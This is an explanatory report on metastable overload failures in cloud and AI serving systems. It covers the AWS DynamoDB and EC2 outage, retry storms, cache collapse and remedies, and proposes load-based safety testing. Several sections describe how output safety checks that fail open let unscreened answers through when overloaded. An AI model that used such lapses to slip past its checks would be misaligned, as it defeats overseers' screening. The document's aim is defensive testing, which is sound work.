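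New connections to DynamoDB failed from 11:48 p.m. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They found the cause at 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses at 2:25. By 2:40 customers could connect again.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, did not recover when DynamoDB did. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical machine and has to renew it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage, and EC2 cannot start a new virtual server on a machine without one. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before they finished, and the manager queued new attempts.

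AWS calls this congestive collapse. It also fits the description of a metastable failure, though AWS doesn't use that term, because repeated attempts kept the manager overloaded after the trigger was gone. The engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several things without success. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the manager held a lease on every machine. The collapse had lasted three hours, slightly longer than the DNS failure that triggered it.

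The delayed work then overloaded the program that sends new virtual servers their network configuration. It built up a large backlog, so some servers started without a working connection. Load balancers tested these servers before their connections worked, and results alternated between healthy and unhealthy. The extra testing slowed the health checks, and automatic failover began to take healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m. EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after DynamoDB's addresses had returned.

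Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but an AI company with an overloaded safety check could not have relied on starting more servers for it until well into the morning. OpenAI's engineers faced a similar obstacle in December 2024, when an overload blocked the command that would have removed its cause.

AWS's support site could bypass an account-data system that failed to respond, but during the outage that system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. For EC2, AWS is adding tests of the lease recovery process to its existing scale tests, and it plans to limit incoming work based on the queue length in the system that distributes network data.

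### One hundred conversations and a small backup

Pandey and Singh gave up on a backup provider that accepted only 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations switched to it at once, it rejected most of them, and the software retried after exactly two seconds. One hundred clients retrying every two seconds send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The clients all retried at the same moment, and there was never a quiet period in which the limit could reset. The gateway eventually ran out of network connections and crashed, and no conversation survived the switch. Their *Failure Atlas* classes this retry storm as a loud failure, but it would be silent if it hit a safety check that fails open, meaning one that lets requests through when it can't run.

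Pandey and Singh then had each client wait about twice as long after each failure, up to 30 seconds (exponential backoff), and add a random delay of up to a second (jitter) so that clients don't all return together. Pandey and Singh conclude that backoff with jitter is both necessary and sufficient to prevent the storm, but their evidence that it is sufficient is weak, because their final run, which had no dropped connections, left out the provider with the strict limit.

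Backoff also would probably not have saved most of the conversations. The backup accepts 15 requests a minute, so it needs about six minutes to accept 100, however they are spaced. The new policy allows five retries, with waits of roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, so a client stops retrying after little more than half a minute. Backoff would probably have prevented the crash, but only a larger backup or much longer waits could have served everyone.

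### Retries on an overloaded model server

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for AI services. Zhang and Wang ran a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor with the vLLM server. Requests arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. By the threshold rule, the server would be certain to recover only at loads below 25% of capacity.

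They also tested several remedies. With cancellation, the server stops working on an attempt once the client has given up. A retry budget rejects retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts. If the server is still working on an earlier attempt, coalescing connects the retry to that attempt so the server doesn't start again.

| Setting | Service in the 12 minutes after the surge |
|---|---|
| No retries | Recovered after 8 to 9 minutes |
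| Retries | No requests answered |
| Retries with cancellation | No recovery, 12 to 38% of requests answered |
| Retries with a budget | Recovered, but many requests from the surge never got an answer |
| Retries with coalescing | Recovered, and every request got an answer, though some came late |

Two other open models behaved similarly. Even without retries, a surge of less than two minutes disrupted the service for eight minutes, because the server could use only the 40% of capacity left free by normal traffic to clear the backlog.

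Cancellation removes abandoned work from the queue, so its failure to end the overload is surprising. Zhang and Wang found that the queue held roughly 120 seconds of work, so a retry typically reached the processor less than half a second before its own timeout. The server began to read a prompt of about 12,000 tokens, the client gave up, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Attempts that the server later abandoned took up 79 to 85% of all prompt processing. In the simple model of the output check, discarding stale requests does end the overload, because a check takes only about ten milliseconds and few requests expire during one.

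The server's statistics hid much of this because vLLM counts a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears. Its counter missed between a third and half of the prompt tokens the server had processed, so an operator watching it would have greatly underestimated the server's work.

### A collapse without any retries

*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a different feedback loop, which affects AI agents. An agent calls the model many times in one session, and each call repeats almost all of the earlier text. The server caches its previous computation so that it processes only the new part.

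In the experiment, 3.3 new sessions arrived each minute, and the server used only a twelfth of its maximum capacity for reading prompts. When arrivals doubled for ten minutes, the sessions needed more cache than the server had, so it deleted stored work and then had to repeat it. This slowed every session, so sessions stayed open longer and competed with new arrivals for the cache. The share of prompt text that the server had to process because it wasn't in the cache rose from 5% to 73%.

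Arrivals went back to normal, but the server did not recover during the remaining hour. It handled 17 sessions an hour at acceptable quality, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. The server recovered from a smaller surge of 33% within 20 minutes, so a pilot that tested only that surge would have missed the failure.

To find out what sustained the failure, the researchers ran a burst of short sessions, then ended them all at once. Service recovered within two minutes. In a matching run, they let the burst sessions finish on their own, which took up to 25 minutes. By then, enough ordinary sessions had accumulated to keep the server overloaded.

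Under the simple retry threshold, this server would count as stable at any load below its capacity, because nobody retries. Huang and colleagues' general version covers this case, since the overload multiplies the work per call more than tenfold. But an engineer who doesn't know about the cache effect would have no reason to include that factor in the formula. Processor use, queue length and memory use were all well below their limits before the surge.

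*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) independently reports the same loop. It found that suspending sessions in progress ends the failure far more reliably than turning away new ones, which works slowly or not at all.

### Finding the tipping point in advance

Searching for such failures with load tests alone takes a long time, because the outcome depends on many settings. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, most of whom have worked on this problem at AWS, use a series of tools that become slower and more realistic. A mathematical model takes seconds and covers thousands of configurations. A simulation takes minutes and follows individual requests. An emulation takes hours and runs on real machines, but replaces the actual work with pauses. Finally, they stress-test the real service with the settings that appeared most dangerous in the earlier stages.

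The mathematical model tracks how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to be retried. For each combination, it calculates how these counts will probably change next. When these changes are drawn as arrows on a map, the arrows in a healthy region point back towards an empty queue, while those in a dangerous region point towards longer queues and more retries.

Their example is a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients time out after five seconds and retry five times. After a surge of 15 requests a second for ten minutes, the server stays overloaded if its queue can hold 150 requests, but recovers if the queue can hold only 35. Requests wait 15 seconds in a full queue of 150, so every answer arrives after the client has timed out. With a limit of 35, the wait is at most 3.5 seconds and clients still receive their answers.

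The threshold rule gives 10/6, or about 1.7 requests a second, as the safe load for both versions. It is therefore a cautious guarantee, and a system above that load may still recover. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that handles ten requests a second, receives 9.5 and allows three retries. After a surge it remained stuck for more than ten minutes, but limiting traffic to eight requests a second restored it quickly. An operator following the rule would have cut traffic to 2.5 requests a second and turned away far more users than necessary.

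Their paper also defines metastability mathematically. A system is metastable if it has separate groups of states that it enters quickly but leaves only after a very long time. Random variation can eventually free a stuck system, and they use the model to estimate how long that takes and how much a given cut in traffic would shorten that time.

These models must be calibrated with real data. They assume that the next step depends only on the present state, and they replace individual timers with averages. Isaacs and colleagues also found that retries made up a 20% larger share of traffic in the emulation than in the simulation, and had not yet explained the difference. They consider the earlier results useful to an operator only after a test of the real service confirms them.

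### A dispute about the cause

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that this research describes symptoms, and that the underlying fault is a cycle of components that each work correctly alone but disturb one another when they try to recover. It is sensible for a client to retry when it gets no answer, and for a server to work through its queue in order. But together, the retries fill the queue, and the server spends its time on requests whose answers are no longer needed.

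Whether this fault causes a failure depends on the order in which the server handles requests. If it handled first attempts before retries, more clients would get answers and the retries would die out. They consider this a better remedy than turning users away.

They also reject the definition of metastable failure as lasting overload, because of an incident at a large gaming company. A manager program there kept a minimum number of servers active and required a regular signal from each. After some servers crashed, the others became overloaded and failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep. The replacements were overloaded by the time they started and missed their signals too, and the cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered. The visible symptom was that the number of active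 servers kept rising and falling.

Their solution is to delay each sleep command until the replacements are running. They proved that this works in a model of the system, under simplifying assumptions such as sleep commands that take effect instantly. They have not reported a test in production.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The definition by Alvaro and colleagues doesn't mention overload, so it could probably include a system trapped in a cycle, although their models deal only with queues and retries. A more practical difference concerns the system's history. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that this history affects which work comes next, and that models based only on the present state can miss this. They draw their own arrow maps from 1,000 simulated runs, which took about three minutes for the gaming case. But someone must still include the right details in the simulation,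 such as the time it takes to wake a server.

The threshold and the queueing models help engineers who already know of a feedback loop in an AI service work out how much load the service can tolerate. Looking for cycles between components could reveal loops nobody has measured, such as a safety check that slows down, fails its health test and loses servers as a result.

### Remedies and their side effects

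Backoff is the most common advice, but experts disagree about what it achieves. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that exponential backoff removes the retry storm. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues in *What is Backoff For?* (2022) that it usually only postpones the work. If a million people each visit a website once a day, delaying one of them doesn't slow the others. Backoff reduces the total work only when a client has to finish one request before it starts the next, like a worker taking jobs from a list.

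Both can be right, because they assume different loads. In the model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, clients send 30 requests per step and the server can handle 35, so it eventually has capacity for postponed retries. Brooker's warning is about a long overload, when there is no free capacity to wait for. This is closer to 100 conversations with a backup that takes 15 a minute. He also notes that postponed retries form a hidden queue, which may delay recovery.

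Retry budgets limit the extra work directly. With a budget of 10%, the safe load for the output check rises from 50 to 91 answers a second, so the surge in the earlier example would cause no lasting overload. However, some failed requests are never retried, and a budget is hard to enforce when each client keeps its own. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) simulates clients that start with a small reserve of retries and earn more through successful requests. When the same traffic came from 1,000 clients instead of ten, each client sent too few requests to use up its reserve, and together they retried almost without limit. Zhang and Wang avoided this by enforcing one budget at the gateway, where all the traffic passes.

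Coalescing kept the most requests in the experiments, but it conflicted with cancellation. If the server cancelled an abandoned attempt immediately, the retry had no running attempt to join, and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved the problem. Each feature looks sensible when tested alone, so engineers need to test them together under overload.

Load shedding, or rejecting some requests on purpose so that the rest succeed, was the most common remedy in the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. It is hard to know how many requests to reject. Rejecting too few brings no improvement, which can prolong an outage and lead engineers to restart servers as well. Rejected clients may also try again.

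A short queue sheds load automatically. If the output check accepted no more than ten answers at a time, nearly all of those would get a verdict within 200 milliseconds. At 120 answers a second, it would screen about 100, reject the rest immediately, and return to normal when the surge ended. But if the check fails open, the rejected answers, about a sixth of the total, would go out unchecked during that minute. That is much better than three hours with none checked, but it still breaks the safety property. To preserve that property, the gateway has to reject the user's request before the model answers it, or hold the answer back.

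A circuit breaker stops all calls to a component when too many of them fail, and tries again later. This gives an overloaded component time to recover, but Brooker (2022) points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that it can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose a database stores customers by name on three machines and only the machine for A to H is overloaded. The breaker can protect that machine only by also cutting off customers on the two healthy ones. When many small clients each run their own breaker, some trip too early because they see only a few requests.

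According to an article from the IEEE Computer Society, circuit breakers also make a system harder to test because they give it two modes of behaviour. They can lengthen recovery too, by cutting off a component that could still do some of the work. A breaker around a safety check that fails open could do more harm than the overload. If the check is too slow only for long documents, and these make up 10% of the traffic, a breaker set to trip at 10% failures would switch off screening for the other 90% too.

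## What safety testing before deployment should cover

Reliability engineers test how a service behaves under overload, and safety researchers test whether a model refuses harmful requests. To find the failures described so far, a company has to run both kinds of test at once. The table lists eight tests. Seeded prompts are known harmful prompts that testers mix into ordinary traffic.

| Test | What testers do | What they measure | What counts as a pass |
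|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation at peak | Run the usual safety tests on the production software and hardware at the forecast peak load | Refusals, compared with the same prompts on an idle service | No drop beyond a limit set in advance |
| Seeded prompts | Mix known harmful prompts into the load | Check coverage and real catch rate | Both stay above their thresholds |
| Load past capacity | Raise the load until something breaks | What breaks first, and at what load | The service refuses excess requests and releases no more unscreened answers than before |
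| Broken checks | Slow or stop each safety check | What reaches the user, and whether an alarm sounds | The intended rule applies and staff notice |
| Forced fallbacks | Send all test traffic to each fallback | The full set of safety results, and capacity | The same thresholds as in normal mode |
| Overlapping requests | Make requests read and change the same data at once | The final data, and who receives whose data | Limits hold and no data crosses between users |
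| Surge, then normal load | Overload the service briefly | Time until coverage and speed recover | Recovery within a set time, without human help |
| Reviewer drill | Send many requests for help at once | Waiting time and the share of planted faults caught | Waits stay short and reviewers stay accurate |

The methods for creating load and faults come from established reliability practice. The safety measurements and pass marks are inferred from the failures described in earlier sections, so the programme as a whole has no track record.

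### Where reliability tests stop short

Much of the programme extends advice in Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide to overloads that spread from one component to others. Google recommends loading each component separately until it breaks, because nobody knows which will break first. Testers should raise the load gradually in one run and suddenly in another, since a gradual rise gives caches time to fill. They should then return the load to normal and check whether the component recovers by itself. If the service stores data, they should also check that its results are correct at high load.

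An AI service could pass these tests and still be unsafe. Google considers it better for an overloaded service to return some errors or lower-quality results than to try to serve every request fully. An unscreened answer is a lower-quality result that looks normal, and a load test that counts success codes would record it as a success. Google also advises testers to make sure that the failure of a noncritical component, such as spelling suggestions in a search engine, doesn't interfere with the rest of the service. If designers have classed a safety check as noncritical, a check that lets answers through when it fails would pass this test. Testers therefore need to count separately the answers sent without a verdict from the safety check.

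An overloaded service should refuse excess requests before the model answers them, for safety as well as reliability. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* recommends dropping them at the front end to protect the components behind it.

### Harmful prompts at full load

A safety evaluation at peak load has to use the same model version, numerical precision, server software and processors as the deployed service. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the service's batch setting and on its kernels, with ordinary capability questions alongside the harmful prompts. If both kinds of answer change equally often under load, the model is generally unstable, but if refusals change more often, the problem is specific to safety. Testers should also record the batch sizes that the server actually used, because requests sent together don't always run in the same batch.

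Existing methods for repeated testing could also vary the load. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* describes a method that samples identical prompts many times at controlled settings such as temperature. Models with similar scores on shallow tests failed at substantially different rates when sampled repeatedly. This method measures the effect of volume. To measure the effect of load as well, testers could run half the repetitions on an idle service and half at peak load.

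Seeded prompts work well for testing an input check, which reads the prompt. An output check is harder to test this way because the model refuses most harmful prompts, and a refusal gives the check nothing to catch. If the model complies with 1% of harmful prompts, testers would need about 63,000 of them to obtain 628 harmful answers. Testers can more easily keep a set of harmful answers and substitute them for the model's own just before the output check. They have to do this in a test environment or on test accounts so that the stored answers can't reach real users.

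### Breaking checks and fallbacks on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. A safety check can fail by never replying, replying late, returning an error immediately or returning a default score. Testers should inject all four faults because a gateway may handle them differently. For example, Hadrian's sample configuration blocks a request after a timeout but allows it after an error.

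Partial faults, such as a small share of requests hanging, need a separate test. Google describes a front end with 1,000 threads that receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request normally takes 100 milliseconds, so only 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests start to hang until a 100-second deadline, those requests alone would need 5,000 threads, and about 80% of all requests would fail. A gateway that waits that long for a hanging safety check could fail in the same way. If the gateway instead used a short timeout and released answers whenever the check timed out, 5% of answers would go out unscreened, and average response times would barely change.

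The test should also show whether anyone notices a failure. Anthropic's misplaced flag went unnoticed for eleven months. After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI said it would deliberately roll out bad changes to confirm that its systems detect them and roll them back. An AI company could test its safety checks the same way, by deploying a configuration that switches one off and timing how long the alarm takes.

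To check fallbacks, testers send all test traffic to one substitute at a time and repeat the full safety evaluation. They then repeat the seeded-prompt test at the load the fallback would receive in a real failure, because a safe substitute can still lack the capacity for that load. If there are too many combinations to test, the company has to reduce the number of modes, as Microsoft did for Bing.

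### Overlapping requests and busy reviewers

Exposing race conditions depends more on the timing of requests than on their volume. Testers can add a delay between reading a record and changing it, then send several requests during that delay. They should use at least two user accounts so they can detect data leaking between users. They should also set spending and capacity limits low enough that the requests' combined usage would exceed them. The system passes if its final state is one the requests could have produced by running one after another.

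The reviewer drill should use the staffing planned for an ordinary shift and simulate an event that causes many systems to request help at once, such as a blackout for robotaxis or a changed payment page for agents. The company should measure how long requests wait and how long managers take to bring in more staff or suspend the service. Testers should also plant faulty requests and make sure that none can take effect.

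Thirty planted faults are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60% in the share that reviewers catch. If the pass mark is 23 faults caught, reviewers who catch 60% would pass about 4% of the time, and reviewers who still catch 90% would pass about 99% of the time. Staff who know about the drill may be more careful than usual, so the results are probably optimistic.

### A plan for one chat service

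Suppose a chat service expects a peak of 60 answers a second. Its output check, the same one as in earlier examples, handles 100 answers a second and times out after 200 milliseconds. For ordinary content the check fails open, and the company wants coverage of at least 99.9%, a compromise that still allows up to 216 unscreened answers an hour at peak. For the most dangerous content, the check should fail closed, and the system should pass the test only if no answer goes out unscreened at any load.

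The company first needs to know how many seeded answers can distinguish 99.9% coverage from 99%. If the check skips a share *q* of *n* seeded answers, the chance that it skips at most *c* is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of

C(*n*, *k*) *qᵏ*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. For each *c*, the table gives the smallest *n* at which a service with only 99% coverage has at most a 5% chance of passing.

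| Skipped answers allowed | Seeded answers needed | Chance that a service with 99.9% coverage passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

A test that allows no skips needs the fewest seeded answers, but it would fail a good service about a quarter of the time. The company therefore uses 628 seeded answers and allows two skips. This test can distinguish 99.9% coverage from 99%, but it can't show that coverage is at least 99.9%. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 seeded answers with none skipped.

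Testers should spread the seeded answers out, because answers that arrive in the same burst tend to be late together. Seeding one every three seconds gives 628 in just over 31 minutes. At 75 answers a second, a backlog in the simple queueing model usually clears within a second or two, so the seeded answers are nearly independent. Close to capacity, backlogs last much longer, and the same number of seeded answers gives a less reliable result.

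| Stage | Answers per second | Duration | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 32 minutes | None, records the normal catch rate |
| Forecast peak | 60 | 32 minutes | At most 2 seeded answers skipped, and 99.9% coverage of all traffic |
| Peak plus 25% | 75 | 32 minutes | The same |
| Past capacity | 80 to 130, in steps of 10 | 5 minutes each | The gateway refuses excess requests, and coverage of released answers stays at 99.9% |
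| Surge | 120, then 60 | 1 minute, then 15 | Coverage returns to 99.9% within 2 minutes and stays there |

At the two peak stages, testers also compare the verdict on each seeded answer with its baseline verdict. If the check caught 95% of the seeded answers at baseline, or about 597, the company might allow at most six of those to get through under load, whether because the check was skipped or because its verdict changed.

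The queueing model predicts that the service would pass at 60 answers a second, with 99.97% coverage. At 75 answers a second, coverage falls to 99.3%, and about 950 of 141,000 answers go unscreened. The check would skip about four of the 628 seeded answers on average, with roughly a one in five chance of skipping no more than two. The count over all traffic determines the result, so the service fails. In this model, about 10% more capacity for the check would be enough to pass.

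The test still needs the seeded answers because harmful answers may take longer to check. If they take the extra 100 milliseconds assumed in an earlier example, the check would skip about 11 of the 628 seeded answers at the forecast peak, and the test would almost certainly fail, even though coverage of all traffic would still be 99.97%. Extending the timeout to 300 milliseconds would fix this at the forecast peak.

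The surge stage tests for an overload that sustains itself. Without retries, the backlog would clear in about half a minute. If the gateway retried every timed-out check once, 60 answers a second would produce 120 checks a second, more than the service can handle, and the service would not recover.

The company also needs a stopping rule. Each peak stage fails as soon as a third seeded answer is skipped, and passes only if all 628 have run with fewer than three skipped. Testers may repeat a failed stage only after changing something. Otherwise, a service with 99% coverage and a 5% chance of passing each time would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Testers stop the whole test if it slows the service for real users or if a stored harmful answer leaves the test environment.

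### Sources of realistic traffic

Load generators, which send artificial requests, are the easiest way to reach a chosen request rate. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, they exercise much of the code but reproduce few of the states a live system can be in. A generator that repeats the same prompts, for example, fills the cache with them and makes the server look faster than it would be with real users. Artificial requests can also have real effects. Google warns that a test of a billing system might charge customers' credit cards, and an agent in a load test could send real emails.

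Shadow traffic is a copy of live requests that goes to a test system, which discards its answers. The requests are realistic, but if the test system shares a cache with the live one, each copied request finds data that the original has just stored, and the test system looks faster than it is. Users also never see the test system's answers, so they don't retry when it is slow. To find a retry storm, testers have to add simulated clients that retry.

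Copying or replaying conversations raises privacy problems because conversations contain personal information. For most load tests, a company can keep the arrival time and length of each request and replace the text. Requests that began with the same text should still do so after the replacement, since that affects caching. Even this data isn't fully anonymous. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, cites a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities can help others identify its user.

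Some production systems are too large or complex to copy. For these, Google suggests testing on a small share of live traffic and, among other things, removing servers instead of adding requests. Suppose ten servers run a safety check and are 30% busy at night. Switching off six raises the load on the other four to 75%. This tests the real software with real requests, but it puts users at risk, so the company should keep the six servers ready to switch back on and block unscreened answers during the test.

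Cost is a reasonable objection to full-size tests. The plan above takes less than two and a half hours, so running it monthly would occupy production-size hardware for about 28 hours a year, or 0.3% of the time. That is affordable if the company can free the hardware in quiet hours, but much less affordable if it has to rent a second system. To test only the output check, the company can replay stored answers with realistic delays instead of paying to run the main model. This replay misses any competition between the check and the model for the same processors.

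Mathematical models and simulations can reduce the number of expensive tests, as in the staged method of Isaacs and colleagues. Tests on the real service also take staff time to write scripts, obtain access and clean up afterwards. Service operators told the researchers that it is valuable to be able to cause even one metastable failure on demand.

### Why a 1% rollout can miss the problem

Many companies release a new version in stages and compare the users who have it with those who don't. The first stage, which Google calls a canary, limits the damage from a bad release and exposes the new version to real requests. But the two groups usually share databases, networks and other components, and a 1% rollout adds almost no load to them.

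Suppose a shared safety check can handle 100 calls a second. The service receives 50 requests a second, and the old version calls the check once per request. The new version calls it twice.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Calls to the check per second | Calls slower than 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0.0045% |
| 1% | 50.5 | 0.0050% |
| 10% | 55 | 0.012% |
| 50% | 75 | 0.67% |
| 80% | 90 | 13.5% |
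| 100% | 100 | Almost all, as the backlog grows |

At 50%, the share of late calls has grown about 150-fold, but comparing the two groups doesn't reveal this because their calls wait in the same queue, so the share grows for both. Google therefore recommends also comparing results with fixed targets. In this example, engineers could find the problem at 1% by counting calls per request in each version and calculating the total number of calls at full release.

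A company should keep each stage of a rollout running through at least one daily peak before it expands the release. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a stage that runs only during quiet hours is unlikely to reveal them.

Monitoring a service after release is necessary because forecasts can be wrong, but it doesn't replace load testing beforehand because it finds the first overload only when real users are already exposed. NIST reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems, and found a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. Other obstacles were privacy, cost and the difficulty of expanding human monitoring as fast as the systems themselves. Relatively few of the papers and workshop comments dealt with whether the infrastructure keeps providing consistent service, which is where a fall in check coverage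 would show up.

### Requirements in law and guidance

The EU's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market. Under *Article 9* (European Commission), they must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, and the worked plan uses metrics and thresholds of this kind. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Neither article mentions load. A regulator could argue that a system whose safety checks lapse at busy times doesn't perform consistently, but this is an interpretation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness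 rules.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association. The duties would not automatically cover an ordinary chat service.

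In its guide to Article 15, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, advises providers to validate robustness on hardware that exactly matches the computing capacity of the final system, and to set performance targets in advance, such as requests per hour. In one of the guide's examples, a system that ranks employees for promotion must meet targets for response time and evaluations per second before each release, because a late score could harm an employee's ranking. The guide also recommends that a system alert the people responsible when robustness is at risk, and that it be able to shut down automatically if they don't respond within a safe time. Waymo's stalled cars show that stopping is not always safe, so the shutdown would need testing too.

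In the United States, NIST publishes a voluntary playbook for managing AI risks. Its suggestions for measuring safety include stress tests under high load and chaos engineering, a form of fault injection. NIST also suggests documenting the conditions under which the system has failed safely and testing whether it returns to normal after an unexpected event. According to a notice on the playbook's *Manage* page, NIST is updating the underlying framework and will then revise the playbook.

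NIST comes closest to calling for safety measurement under load, but it lets developers choose what to measure. Its suggested safety actions, the two EU articles and AESIA's advice on performance do not call for measuring check coverage or refusal rates at a stated load. A company could follow all of them by measuring speed and errors at peak load but refusals only on an idle service.

San Francisco's proposals for robotaxis go further by tying preparation to the size of the fleet. In its February 2026 filing, SFMTA asked the state to require each company to have an emergency plan suited to its fleet and based on its performance in past emergencies. Companies would consult local agencies on these plans and, on request, give them data on the number, duration and location of stoppages. They would also join tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through their response to an imagined emergency,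 and on-road exercises when asked. The city wants these duties to be mandatory because it has found that companies cooperate most when they are waiting for a permit.

The city also wants companies to update their plans as necessary when they add cars or expand their service areas. The same principle would limit how long the chat service's test results stay valid. If its peak of 60 answers a second grows by 5% a month, it will exceed the tested 75 in less than five months, and the company will have to test at a higher load before then.
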